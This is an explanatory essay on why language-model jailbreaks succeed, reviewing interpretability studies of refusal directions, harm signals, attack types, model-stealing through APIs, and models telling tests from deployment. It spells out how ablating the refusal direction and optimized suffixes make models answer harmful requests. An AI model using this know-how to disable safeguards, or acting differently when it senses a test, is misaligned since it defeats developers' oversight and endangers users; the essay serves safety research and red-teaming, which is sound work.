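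A probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, even though its training data included only arguments with other logical structures. Its AUC was 0.96, meaning it scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The information was also still present near the end of the computation. Just before it picks a word, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" was generally larger for valid conclusions and separated them from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, but every gap lay on the "yes" side of the cutoff. Shifting the cutoff by a single number, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

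That last step doesn't require access to activations. A tester could have found the misplaced cutoff from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", if the API returned them, but not from the 1,200 answers alone. So how well behavioral tests can distinguish between mechanisms depends partly on how much of the model's output the API returns.

Villuri and colleagues then put four worked examples in the prompt. These moved the average gap from 4.64 standard deviations above the cutoff to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The examples mostly preserved the order in which the model ranked the arguments and mainly changed its threshold for saying "yes". From the outside, it would have looked as if the model had learned logic from four examples.

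### Examples, roles and attention

Few-shot prompts include worked examples. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how these examples affect safety. They compared two defensive system prompts, both with instructions to refuse harmful requests. The role-based prompt described the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, while the task-based prompt described its task as giving helpful, accurate and safe responses. The researchers then added three examples, showing either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals, and tried six kinds of jailbreak on each combination.

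They report that the ordinary examples raised the share of safe replies by an average of 2.0 percentage points under the role-based prompt and lowered it by 6.6 points under the task-based one. They attribute this to examples reinforcing a role but drawing attention away from a task.

The two averages cover different models. The −6.6 includes a version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers, which the examples made less safe under both prompts. The researchers describe the +2.0 as an average over models without such reasoning. Over the five models behind the −6.6, the role-based average is +0.1. Without the reasoning model, the published results average +1.4 for the role-based prompt and −7.0 for the task-based one. Some contrast remains, but a 21.2-point drop in one model, Qwen-7B-Chat, accounts for most of it. Qwen3-8B became 4.7 points safer with examples under the task-based prompt.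 Across all four datasets in the study, the averages are −0.6 and −3.0, so the examples reduced safety on average under both prompts.

The interaction can also be calculated for each model, as in the factorial design described earlier. The change under the role-based prompt minus the change under the task-based one averages 6.7 points across the five models. If they are treated as a sample of models in general, the 95% interval is about ±12 points around that average, which includes zero. Examples probably did weaken the task-based prompt in Qwen-7B-Chat, where the safe-reply rate also fell on a second dataset, from 94.9% to 80.7%, but the general rule is much less certain.

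Wang and colleagues' theory relies on the arithmetic of softmax weights, in which added tokens dilute the attention left for the instructions. They did not measure attention. In their limitations section, they call their explanations hypotheses and say that measuring attention directly would provide stronger confirmation, but elsewhere they describe the safety scores as validating their theory.

That arithmetic applies equally to both prompts, which are similar in length (22 and 26 words) and both come at the start of the input. The researchers argue that the role-based prompt remains effective because early tokens attract extra attention, but the task-based prompt's tokens are just as early. In one case study they write that the examples pushed the task instruction toward the middle, but their formula puts the system prompt before the examples. Dilution may well occur, but it does not explain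 why one prompt was affected more than the other.

Several rival explanations fit the average scores about as well. The task-based prompt begins by asking for helpful, accurate responses, and the ordinary examples show an assistant giving them, so the examples may have mainly reinforced the instruction to answer the question. This would explain why Llama 2 became 9.7 points less safe with ordinary examples but not with examples of refusals, though Qwen3-8B showed the reverse pattern. Alternatively, the examples may have shifted a threshold for answering, as they did in Villuri and colleagues' logic task. The role-based prompt might then have held up better because it also told the model to refuse "firmly" and always put safety first, instructions that have little to do with roles. Or the examples may have changed the style of the replies in ways that affected the automated judge.

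Testing more prompts could narrow down the possible causes. If dilution is the cause, unrelated text of the same length should do about as much damage as the examples. If the wording of the refusal instruction is the cause, giving both prompts the same instruction should remove the difference.

### Lessons from brain imaging

Inferring a loss of attention from a drop in safety resembles what Poldrack called "reverse inference" in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), a pattern of reasoning he found in many neuroscience studies. Researchers see that a brain area is active during a task. Because earlier studies found the same area active when people used a certain mental process, they conclude that people used that process in the new task. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and the inference would be valid only if no other process activated the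 area.

Poldrack did not want researchers to give it up, only to work out how much it was worth. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a process was engaged should be multiplied by the Bayes factor:

P(activation | process engaged) / P(activation | process not engaged)

He tried this on Broca's area, which is well known for its role in language. In a database of imaging results, it was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8%). The Bayes factor is 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention. Someone who began with even odds that a task involved language should be 69% confident after seeing that the area was active.

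He noted that inferences from behavior have the same limits. In the invented model, each account gives a 27% refusal rate, so the Bayes factor between any two is exactly 1. If the language model complies with the graver request even once, that favors reduced gain by a factor of about 75, because the probability of compliance is 50% under reduced gain and 0.7% under the other accounts. A red-teamer can therefore learn more about the cause from one trial in which the accounts give different probabilities than from a thousand in which they give the same one, although the factor of 75 depends on the invented model's assumptions.

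Reverse inference can provide evidence, as the factor of 2.3 in Poldrack's own calculation shows. Some researchers read Poldrack as showing that all reverse inference is invalid, but *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain-imaging study that relies on such inferences, calls that conclusion overly pessimistic.

### What a double dissociation shows

Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain injury, have long looked for a more demanding pattern called a double dissociation. One patient does badly on the first of two tasks but normally on the second, and another patient does the reverse. The red-teaming equivalent would be one attack that makes a model comply with requests it still rates as harmful, and another that makes it rate requests as harmless while still refusing them. From these two results, it would be natural to conclude that separate parts of the model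 rate harm and refuse requests.

Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), argues that inferring separate systems from a double dissociation is a reasonable inference to the best explanation but not a proof. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) gives a counterexample. One person can be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, even though people don't digest the two foods with separate systems. The pattern can appear even when two tasks normally use exactly the same parts. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the right hand and the legs. Someone who injures their right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write, and someone who injures their legs can still write sitting down but can't pick fruit, because each task has a workaround for only one of the injuries. Similarly, if an attack disrupts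 a language model's usual way of rating a request's harmfulness, the model might rely on a few alarming words instead.

Chance can also produce the pattern. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) obtained apparent double dissociations from an artificial neural network with a single mechanism, and argued that they were just the tails of a bell curve. Red-teamers who try hundreds of prompts and keep the two most striking are especially likely to find such extremes.

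A genuine double dissociation does, however, rule out explanations in which a single process drives both measures in the same direction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a short proof. Suppose both measures depend on one process, and neither ever falls when that process strengthens. If one measure is higher in condition A than in condition B, the process must be stronger in A. If the other measure is higher in B than in A, the process must be stronger in B, which is a contradiction. If the two attacks produced a double dissociation, it would therefore refute any theory in which refusals and harm ratings both rise and fall with one overall level of "safety". A tester could establish that from a chat window. The result would not show whether the two things that vary are separate components or two settings of the same component.

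### Format that looked like awareness

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can tell a test from real use, and found mismatches between their behavior and internals in both directions. In the study, 37 models with public weights classified chat transcripts as tests or real use. Of the models, 24 did better than chance, and the best reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people.

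But tests tend to have a recognizable format, with multiple-choice options and stock phrasing. The researchers therefore used prompts in which format and purpose vary independently, so that some real requests look like benchmark questions and some tests look like casual chat. The best AUC was now 0.62. One Gemma 2 model's AUC dropped from 0.68 to 0.51 because it labeled almost anything in benchmark format a test. The model could have been recognizing tests or just their format, and its original answers fit both explanations equally well. A better set of prompts was enough to distinguish them.

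The same Gemma model's behavior was also misleading in the opposite way. When the researchers reworded the prompts around 400 questions about whether a situation belonged to testing or deployment, the model's accuracy fell from 58% to 34%, as though it could no longer tell the two apart. But a probe trained on the original prompts still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly in the reworded versions, with an AUC of 0.99.

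The answers themselves hint at this. Half the questions were of each kind, so a model that had completely lost the distinction should have scored about 50%. This model scored 34%, which means it called deployment questions tests more often than it did actual test questions. An outside tester could have noticed that the answers still varied with the kind of question, but in the wrong direction.

The probe result also has limits. It comes from one model, Gemma, and a simpler kind of probe stayed near chance on the same material. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. When the researchers pushed Gemma's activations at a single layer along a direction meant to represent tests versus deployment, its classification of transcripts barely changed. In a Llama model, pushing at three layers at once raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, depending on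 the direction of the push, and random pushes of the same size did not have this effect. The Llama result is evidence that such a signal can affect behavior, but it does not show that the one in Gemma did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that internal methods have an identifiability problem too, because researchers can often find several incompatible explanations of the same computation.

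### Recovering internals through an API

Outputs can sometimes reveal something definite about a model's internals. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured the hidden dimension of several commercial OpenAI models by sending them queries. The hidden dimension is the number of entries in the vector a model holds for each token.

Their method relies on the last step of a transformer's computation. It multiplies the final activation, a vector of d numbers, by a fixed matrix W to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but because all the scores come from d numbers, the lists of scores can vary in only d independent ways. The researchers sent a model many random prompts and counted how many of the resulting lists were independent of one another. The count rises with each new prompt until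 it reaches d. In a public model with a known dimension of 2,048, the count leveled off at 2,048.

The APIs returned only the probabilities of the top few tokens, not full lists of scores, but they let users add a bias to chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used these features to reconstruct the full lists. They found dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's older ada and babbage models, and extracted the whole final matrix of both for under $20. They also recovered the dimension of the much more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo, and confirmed with OpenAI that the approach worked.

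The researchers learned this about the model's internals entirely from outside. They could do so because they already knew the form of the last step and needed to find only one number, and because each candidate value would produce a different, countable result. They also had to assume that the model used all d dimensions. On the smallest GPT-2 model, which officially has 768 dimensions, the method gave 757, and they found that the model effectively uses only that many.

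Even here, replacing W with W·G, where G is any invertible matrix, and applying the inverse of G to the activations leaves every score unchanged. The queries can therefore identify only the family of matrices that W belongs to. Methods that extract an entire network from its outputs exist for small, simple networks, but the researchers explain that these do not scale to production language models, partly because they can't handle attention. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

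A red-teamer who attributes a failure to attention saturation is in a much weaker position, because no agreed equation describes how saturation would affect refusals, and so the red-teamer has nothing comparable to count.

### Whether the mechanism matters

Many people who work on safety could reply that they don't need to know the mechanism. If a prompt reliably gets dangerous instructions out of a model, the developer can delay the release, block the prompt or train against it, and a regulator can require it to do so. AISI's replays were alarming whether or not Mythos 5 was engaged in motivated reasoning. Even Santos-Grueiro, whose theorem is about what behavioral tests cannot identify, accepts that they detect concrete failures and effectively reduce risk. But Barez and colleagues think safety-critical uses also require understanding the internal mechanism.

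The best reason to identify the mechanism is that a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three faults that can all produce the same uninformative answers. If the model's scores rank the cases correctly but the cutoff is misplaced, moving the cutoff fixes the problem. If the model has computed the answer but its final scores don't reflect it, a new cutoff won't help, and the repair requires internal access. If the model never computed the answer, there is nothing to recover. They found this last fault when they asked a model where an ant would end up after a long series of moves on a grid. Both the model's scores and the probe were close to chance.

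Developers can try a repair without first getting the diagnosis right, run the tests again and keep whatever works. This is often sensible, and much of engineering works this way, but the result depends on which tests they run.

In the invented model, suppose the role has cut the gain to a sixth, but the developer believes it raised the threshold and so lowers the threshold by 5. For the original request, the bracket returns to 4 and the refusal rate to 98%. The model refuses the graver request 99% of the time, so it now passes every test that revealed the failure. But the new threshold is −3, which gives a completely harmless request (h = 0) a bracket of 3. The model refuses such a request 95% of the time, compared with 12% before the repair. Testing a few harmless requests would expose the mistake, and a developer who had seriously considered that the role might have cut the gain would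 have known to include them.

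## What interpretability studies have found about refusal and its failure

In the invented model, no request could show whether the harm signal was weaker or the threshold for refusing was higher. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for a harm signal inside the network, change it, and see whether refusals change too. Most of these studies use small and medium-sized models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

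### Finding a refusal direction

Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2024. A researcher runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and records the activation at one layer and one token. The token is usually one of the template markers after the user's message, when the model has read the whole request and is about to reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

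r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each prompt and keeps what separates the two sets. The researcher scales r to length one, repeats the calculation at many layers and tokens, and selects the vector that controls refusal best.

To remove the direction from an activation x, the researcher calculates

x′ = x − (x·r)r

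The dot product x·r measures how far x points along r. Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then x·r is 2 and x′ = x − 2r = (0.8, −0.6), which is the part of x at right angles to r. Researchers usually remove the direction at every layer and token, because a later layer could otherwise add it back. To add the direction, they replace x with x + αr, usually at a single layer, where α sets the strength.

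Arditi and colleagues both removed and added the refusal direction in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, which shows that their refusals normally depend on the direction. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, so the direction can also produce a refusal where there was no reason for one. The researchers also found that adversarial suffixes, strings of odd-looking text that an algorithm optimizes and attaches to the end of a request, suppress the direction. These results give a component-level account of a jailbreak, in which the prompt suppresses the direction and suppressing it by hand has the same effect.

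*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them, not by whether they were harmful. Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) calls its direction a "harmfulness direction" and supports the name by showing that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions. Arditi and colleagues had used the same evidence to identify a refusal direction.

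### Recognizing harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish how models encode harmfulness from how they encode refusal. They noticed that models refused harmful instructions much less often when the template tokens after the user's message were missing. This suggested that important processing happens between the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, so they compared the activations at those two positions.

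The researchers examined the models' mistakes, which were plainly worded harmful instructions that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. For each mistake, they checked whether its activation lay closer to those of correctly refused harmful instructions or to those of correctly accepted harmless ones. Harmful instructions that the model accepted lay closer to the refused harmful ones at the last token of the instruction, but closer to the accepted harmless ones at the last token of the prompt. The activations were therefore grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by whether the model was about to refuse at the end of the prompt.

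The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from the difference between averages at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell from refusals that the two had different functions.

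Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A model would normally answer "No" for a request about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The researchers conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm.

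The other half of the experiment weakens that conclusion. For a request about making a bomb, the normal answer was "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". The direction seems to push the answer toward "No" whatever the question, so an unchanged "No" about the cake is weak evidence about the model's judgment. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked whether a direction that produces the answer "No" really mediates refusal, since a model that was truly refusing would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. The experiment does establish that the directions differ, because they have the same effect on an ordinary request and opposite effects on a question about harm.

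If a model represents harm and refusal separately, researchers can try to measure whether a jailbreak hides the harm from the model or stops the model from refusing despite recognizing the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harm signal strong. A classifier based on the harm signal identified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter.

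*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a similar gap in a small Qwen model. A monitor reading the harm signal caught every harmful prompt under attack, with no false alarms. But adding the signal back also made the model refuse many benign requests.

### Three attacks with different internal patterns

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals while models processed three kinds of successful jailbreak, which assigned the model a persona, reworded the request, or disguised it as computer code. The readings below come from a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

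| Attack | Harm signal after the prompt | Refusal signal after the prompt | Harm signal during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persona** | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| **Rewording** | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| **Code disguise** | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona attack fits the account in which the model recognizes harm but doesn't act on it, and the code disguise fits the one in which the model fails to recognize harm, at least before it starts to reply. Rewording is harder to explain, because if the refusal signal decides whether a model refuses, a model with that signal present should not have complied. Chua and colleagues also list among their findings that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their own result for rewording contradicts this.

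Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that the same rewording attack instead lowered activation along the refusal direction, as did the five other attacks they tried. They averaged over all layers, while Chua and colleagues' plot shows only one. Both measurements could be correct, but then a statement such as "this attack suppresses refusal" needs to specify the layer. The separation between harm and refusal also depends on depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions nearly merge around layer 12 and diverge in later layers, so the table could not be drawn up for the layers where they nearly merge.

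The last column comes from directions that Chua and colleagues extracted from the first 32 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. They write that the model "knows what it is producing". A more cautious interpretation is that activations during a harmful reply reflect its harmful content, as we would expect. The researchers measured the signal at the token where it peaked for each kind of attack, so it may be weaker over the whole reply.

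They then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together, both at the end of the prompt and during the reply. The average attack success rate fell to between a fifth and a quarter of its former level in both main models. The defense is promising, and the result gives some support to the diagnosis, but the training also included direct practice at refusing harmful requests, which could explain part of the improvement.

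A jailbreak may also succeed by strengthening the tendency to agree. *JailbreakLens* (2024) tracked attention heads that push toward an affirmative reply and others that push toward a refusal. Under attacks with optimized suffixes, the score for the affirmative heads rose from −0.02 to 0.98, and the score for the refusal heads did not fall. This seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' finding that suffixes suppress the refusal direction. However, *JailbreakLens* measured selected heads, while Arditi and colleagues measured a direction to which many parts of the network contribute.

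### More than one refusal direction

The strict claim that refusal depends on a single direction has not held up. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for a direction instead of calculating one from averages. They started with a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it so that removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left its replies to harmless ones unchanged, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

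The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones or better, and did less damage to the model's other behavior. Removing the averaged direction from Gemma 2 9B cut its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the optimized direction cut it only to 56.7. So part of the averaged direction is not needed for refusal.

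Wollschläger and colleagues next looked for whole families of directions. They searched for vectors b₁ to bₙ, all at right angles, such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

also controls refusal. Such a family is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

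The five dimensions do not necessarily correspond to five mechanisms. Two perpendicular directions can still affect the same process, because later layers mix what earlier layers kept separate. The researchers showed this by removing one direction and finding that a perpendicular one weakened in later layers. They then defined a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer.

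Several directions came close to that standard while still controlling refusal, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once produced more harmful replies, and removing four produced more than removing the single averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions taken from different layers did not produce this increase.

This is good evidence that refusal has more than one part, but weaker evidence of how many, because the researchers optimized every direction toward the same target replies, which they had generated using the original averaged direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. An optimizer can also find a vector that disrupts refusal even if ordinary prompts never vary along it. To address this, they trained suffixes to suppress one of the new directions,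 and the suffixes produced harmful replies 36% of the time. Input text can therefore affect that direction, but this doesn't show whether jailbreaks in normal use do.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about counting. It extracts directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. The directions differ, though those for safety refusals are more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produces nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

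### Why removing one direction is enough

Coalson and Hong confirmed in four models that removing one direction disables refusal, even though refusal may have several parts. They call such models "fail-open", meaning that a partial failure leads to compliance.

A simple calculation shows how both findings could be true. Suppose a model refuses when contributions from four directions add up to at least 10, and each contributes 3, for a total of 12. Removing any one of them leaves 9, and the model complies. Other prompts might start from a higher total, so that the model complies only after two or three directions are removed, which would explain why removing more directions has a larger effect. Nobody has shown that refusal is a sum of this kind, but the example shows that a model could have several refusal directions and still stop refusing when one is removed.

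Coalson and Hong tried to train a backup refusal mechanism into a model. They found a refusal direction, removed it, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without it. They then looked for the direction the model now used, removed both, and trained it again. They continued this way for ten rounds, each time removing every direction found so far. In the resulting version of Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful replies from 0% to 1%. In a version trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%.

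They also measured how much jailbreaks reduced activation along the first five directions in the retrained Llama model. An optimized suffix reduced it by only 10% to 15% along each direction. Two other attacks reduced it by 53% to 58% along the first two directions and by 25% to 45% along the next three. In models without the extra training, jailbreaks had reduced activation along the single averaged direction by as much as 83%. The average attack success rate for Llama 3 8B fell from 10.9% to 0.5%.

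Coalson and Hong attribute the improvement to the directions that stay active under attack. But when they removed all ten directions, the model still refused nearly every plain harmful request, so it must have had some other means of refusing. The last five directions barely responded to harmful prompts even before removal, and the researchers suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a search for directions doesn't capture. The training clearly works against these attacks. The drop of 10% to 58% shows that some refusal signals survive a jailbreak, but not that those signals make the model refuse.

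### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

These studies look for patterns that hold across many prompts. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) instead ask why one particular jailbreak worked, using a method they call LOCA, for "local" and "causal".

Some researchers argue that an explanation of why a jailbreak works should be local, causal and minimal. It should be local because different attacks may act on different internal concepts, and an attack that works for a request about violence may fail for one about hacking. It should be causal because a jailbreak changes many activations, most of which may have nothing to do with its success. It should be minimal because replacing all the activations with those from the plain, refused request would restore the refusal without showing which changes made the jailbreak work.

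LOCA starts with such a pair, a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It also needs directions that people can interpret, which it takes from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large dictionary. Researchers label a dictionary vector by examining the texts in which it is most active. The method then proceeds as follows:

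1. It matches the tokens of the two prompts. The jailbreak is usually longer, so LOCA repeats tokens of the plain request until the lengths agree. The template tokens after the request are the same in both.
2. For each token and each dictionary vector v, it estimates what would happen if the jailbreak's activation took on the plain request's value along v.
3. It makes the change with the best estimate, runs the rest of the network again, and recalculates all the estimates before choosing the next.

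The estimate in the second step is a product of two numbers:

(gradient · v) × ((plain activation − jailbreak activation) · v)

The gradient measures how small changes in the activation affect the gap between the two prompts' predictions for the first word of the reply. The first factor is therefore how fast the gap changes along v, and the second is how far the activation would move. If the gap shrinks by 0.2 per unit and the activation would move 3 units, the estimated change in the gap is −0.6. LOCA picks the change with the most negative estimate. It has to recalculate the estimates after each change because one change can make another unnecessary.

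Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from a collection of 10,800 prompts built with 35 attack methods. Each change LOCA makes affects one token along one vector, whereas ordinary steering alters every token in a prompt, often 50 to 200 of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal after an average of six to eight changes when applied to the early layers. In Gemma 3 27B, it needed about nine changes and was reliable only from layer 36 onward.

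Two earlier methods generally failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because other researchers designed them to find vectors that influence refusal in general, and Kumar and Ahuja adapted them to explain single jailbreaks. But it still helps explain why they fail. Both methods average their estimates over all the tokens and choose every change from one initial ranking. When Kumar and Ahuja built versions of LOCA with those limitations and tested them on Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped on every measure.

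Kumar and Ahuja's main test of success is lenient, because it counts a refusal as restored if the first token of the reply matches the first token of the original refusal. In a separate study of a Qwen model, *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), interventions recovered the opening "I'm" of an apology, but the model continued with "happy". Kumar and Ahuja used a judge that reads whole replies on some of the Llama cases, and they list failures of the first-token test among the method's limitations. The word "minimal" is also slightly too strong. LOCA takes the best next step each time and does not compare all possible sets of six, so a smaller set may exist.

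In one case, a jailbreak told Llama that it was operating in a privileged mode and asked for help buying firearms illegally. To restore the refusal, it was enough to strengthen a middle-layer vector that is active on harmful requests and weaken another that is active on harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak worked by hiding the harm and making the request resemble ordinary programming work.

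At an earlier layer, restoring the refusal under the same jailbreak took five changes, and the explanation was harder to follow because the last change strengthened a vector associated with harmless questions. That should have made a refusal less likely, and Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misread the vector. The change still restored the refusal, so the causal part of the explanation holds, but a causal explanation in terms of concepts also depends on labeling those concepts correctly. A set of changes that restores a refusal may also compensate for the attack's damage somewhere other than where it occurred.

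### Where refusal takes shape

Hu and colleagues used causal tracing to map where in a prompt a refusal comes from. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?" They saved the activations from the harmful prompt, copied those for one token and three neighboring layers into the model as it read the harmless prompt, and checked whether it refused to help with the cake. They repeated this for each token and layer to find which activations were enough to produce a refusal.

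Copying activations from before the word that differs has no effect, since the two prompts are identical up to that point. Copying them at the harmful word works even in early layers, because it brings in the word itself. At the token just after it, copying has almost no effect in early layers, but in the middle layers it has the strongest effect apart from that at the word itself. The effect then fades over the following tokens and partly recovers at the last one. Hu and colleagues found the same general pattern over 40 pairs of prompts, with the effective layers getting deeper as the distance from the harmful word increased.

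Hu and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where the model forms its decision to refuse. But the copied activations might instead carry the information that the request concerns a bomb, and leave the decision to later layers. Hu and colleagues say that their experiments show which activations are sufficient for a refusal, but not which individual parts are necessary. The alternative reading also agrees better with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the instruction, and by the coming reply only at the end of the template.

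LOCA shows a similar pattern in Llama. In early layers it mostly changes tokens in the request, and in middle layers it shifts toward the template tokens and punctuation. Results from three different methods thus suggest that information about harm starts in the request and that the later parts of the prompt become more important in deeper layers.

The order of tokens also limits what some jailbreaks can do. In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix placed after a harmful request can't change what the model computed from the request. Any harm signal the plain request produces by its last word is still there, and the suffix can only affect what happens afterward. An attack that rewords the request or puts a story in front of it can change the harm signal itself.

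Hu and colleagues built a detector on this idea and trained it on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, after filtering out known jailbreaks. It detected 85% to 97% of suffix attacks across three models, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. It also worked on attacks that embed the request in other text, a result that the argument from token order cannot explain. Hu and colleagues say the detector may fail on encoded requests that the model never decodes.

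### One mechanism or several

Many jailbreaks weaken the model's internal refusal signal. All six attacks in Coalson and Hong's study lowered activation along the refusal direction, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a marked drop at the last token of adversarial prompts. This drop is not enough to show that jailbreaks share a mechanism, because it partly reflects the fact that the model is about to comply. Zhao and colleagues showed that activations at the end of the prompt are grouped by what the model is about to do, so a model that is about to comply will tend to show a weak refusal signal there, whatever led it to comply.

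Lowering a model's harmfulness signal further does not reliably make an attack more successful. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* found that distracting questions and poems lowered the signal most but were not the most successful attacks, which suggests that success also depends on other factors. The size of the drop also varied between models, with Vicuna 13B showing the largest and MPT 7B a much smaller one.

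The most plausible interpretation is that many jailbreaks leave the refusal signal weak late in the prompt, but do so in different ways. Some prevent the model from recognizing the harm while others do not, and some may work mainly by making the model more inclined to agree. The evidence that jailbreaks work in different ways is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of ways, because the number depends on which layer, directions and prompts the researchers choose.

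A red-teamer who sees only compliance could not have told these routes apart. Asking the model whether the request is harmful would help less than it seems, because adding the refusal direction switched the answer about the bomb to "No". The position of the attack text is a better external clue, since a suffix cannot change how the model processed the request before it. That clue is missing for the three attacks that Chua and colleagues compared. A monitor that measures the harm signal at the end of the prompt would probably catch their persona attack and miss the code disguise, although a red-teamer would report both as the same kind of success.

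## Attention saturation: what it could mean and what has been measured

Only attention moves information between tokens, so the last tokens of a prompt can reflect a harmful request only if attention carries information from it to them. Attention is therefore a plausible cause when a model refuses a short request but complies when the same request is placed among thousands of words of other text. A red-teamer who calls this "attention saturation" could mean at least five things.

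| Reading | What it claims | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Input dilution** | The harmful text is a smaller share of the input | Count the words |
| **Attention dilution** | The harmful text receives a smaller share of the attention weight | Read the weights |
| **Capture** | A few particular tokens take most of the weight | Read the weights on those tokens |
| **Exhausted capacity** | The model runs out of something, as an overloaded person does | No agreed measure |
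| **Saturated attention in transformer theory** | Only the top-scoring tokens receive any weight | Compare the weights with the scores |

A tester with only a chat window can check for input dilution and nothing else in the table.

The idea that attention capacity can be exhausted comes from people, who tire and follow one conversation less well while listening to another. In a transformer, the attention weights in each head sum to one whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. The model also computes new weights for every token it processes, so reading one passage doesn't use up anything it needs for the next. Models have a maximum input length, but they also fail on much shorter inputs.

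In transformer theory, "saturated attention" divides all the weight equally among the tokens tied for the highest score and gives the rest nothing, as defined in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021). With scores of 5, 5 and 1, the saturated weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, while ordinary softmax gives about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. If a harmful request alone has the top score, a saturated head keeps all its weight on the request however much lower-scoring text a tester adds, which is nearly the opposite of dilution. But if every token ties, the head spreads its weight evenly over the whole input.

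### The arithmetic of dilution

Ordinary softmax attention can lose weight to filler. Suppose one token of the request has a score that is higher by a than the scores of n other tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is

e^a / (e^a + n)

With a = 5, the weight falls from 37% when n is 250 to 0.46% when n is 32,000. To keep the weight at 37%, a would have to rise by ln 128, or about 4.85, because there are 128 times as many competitors.

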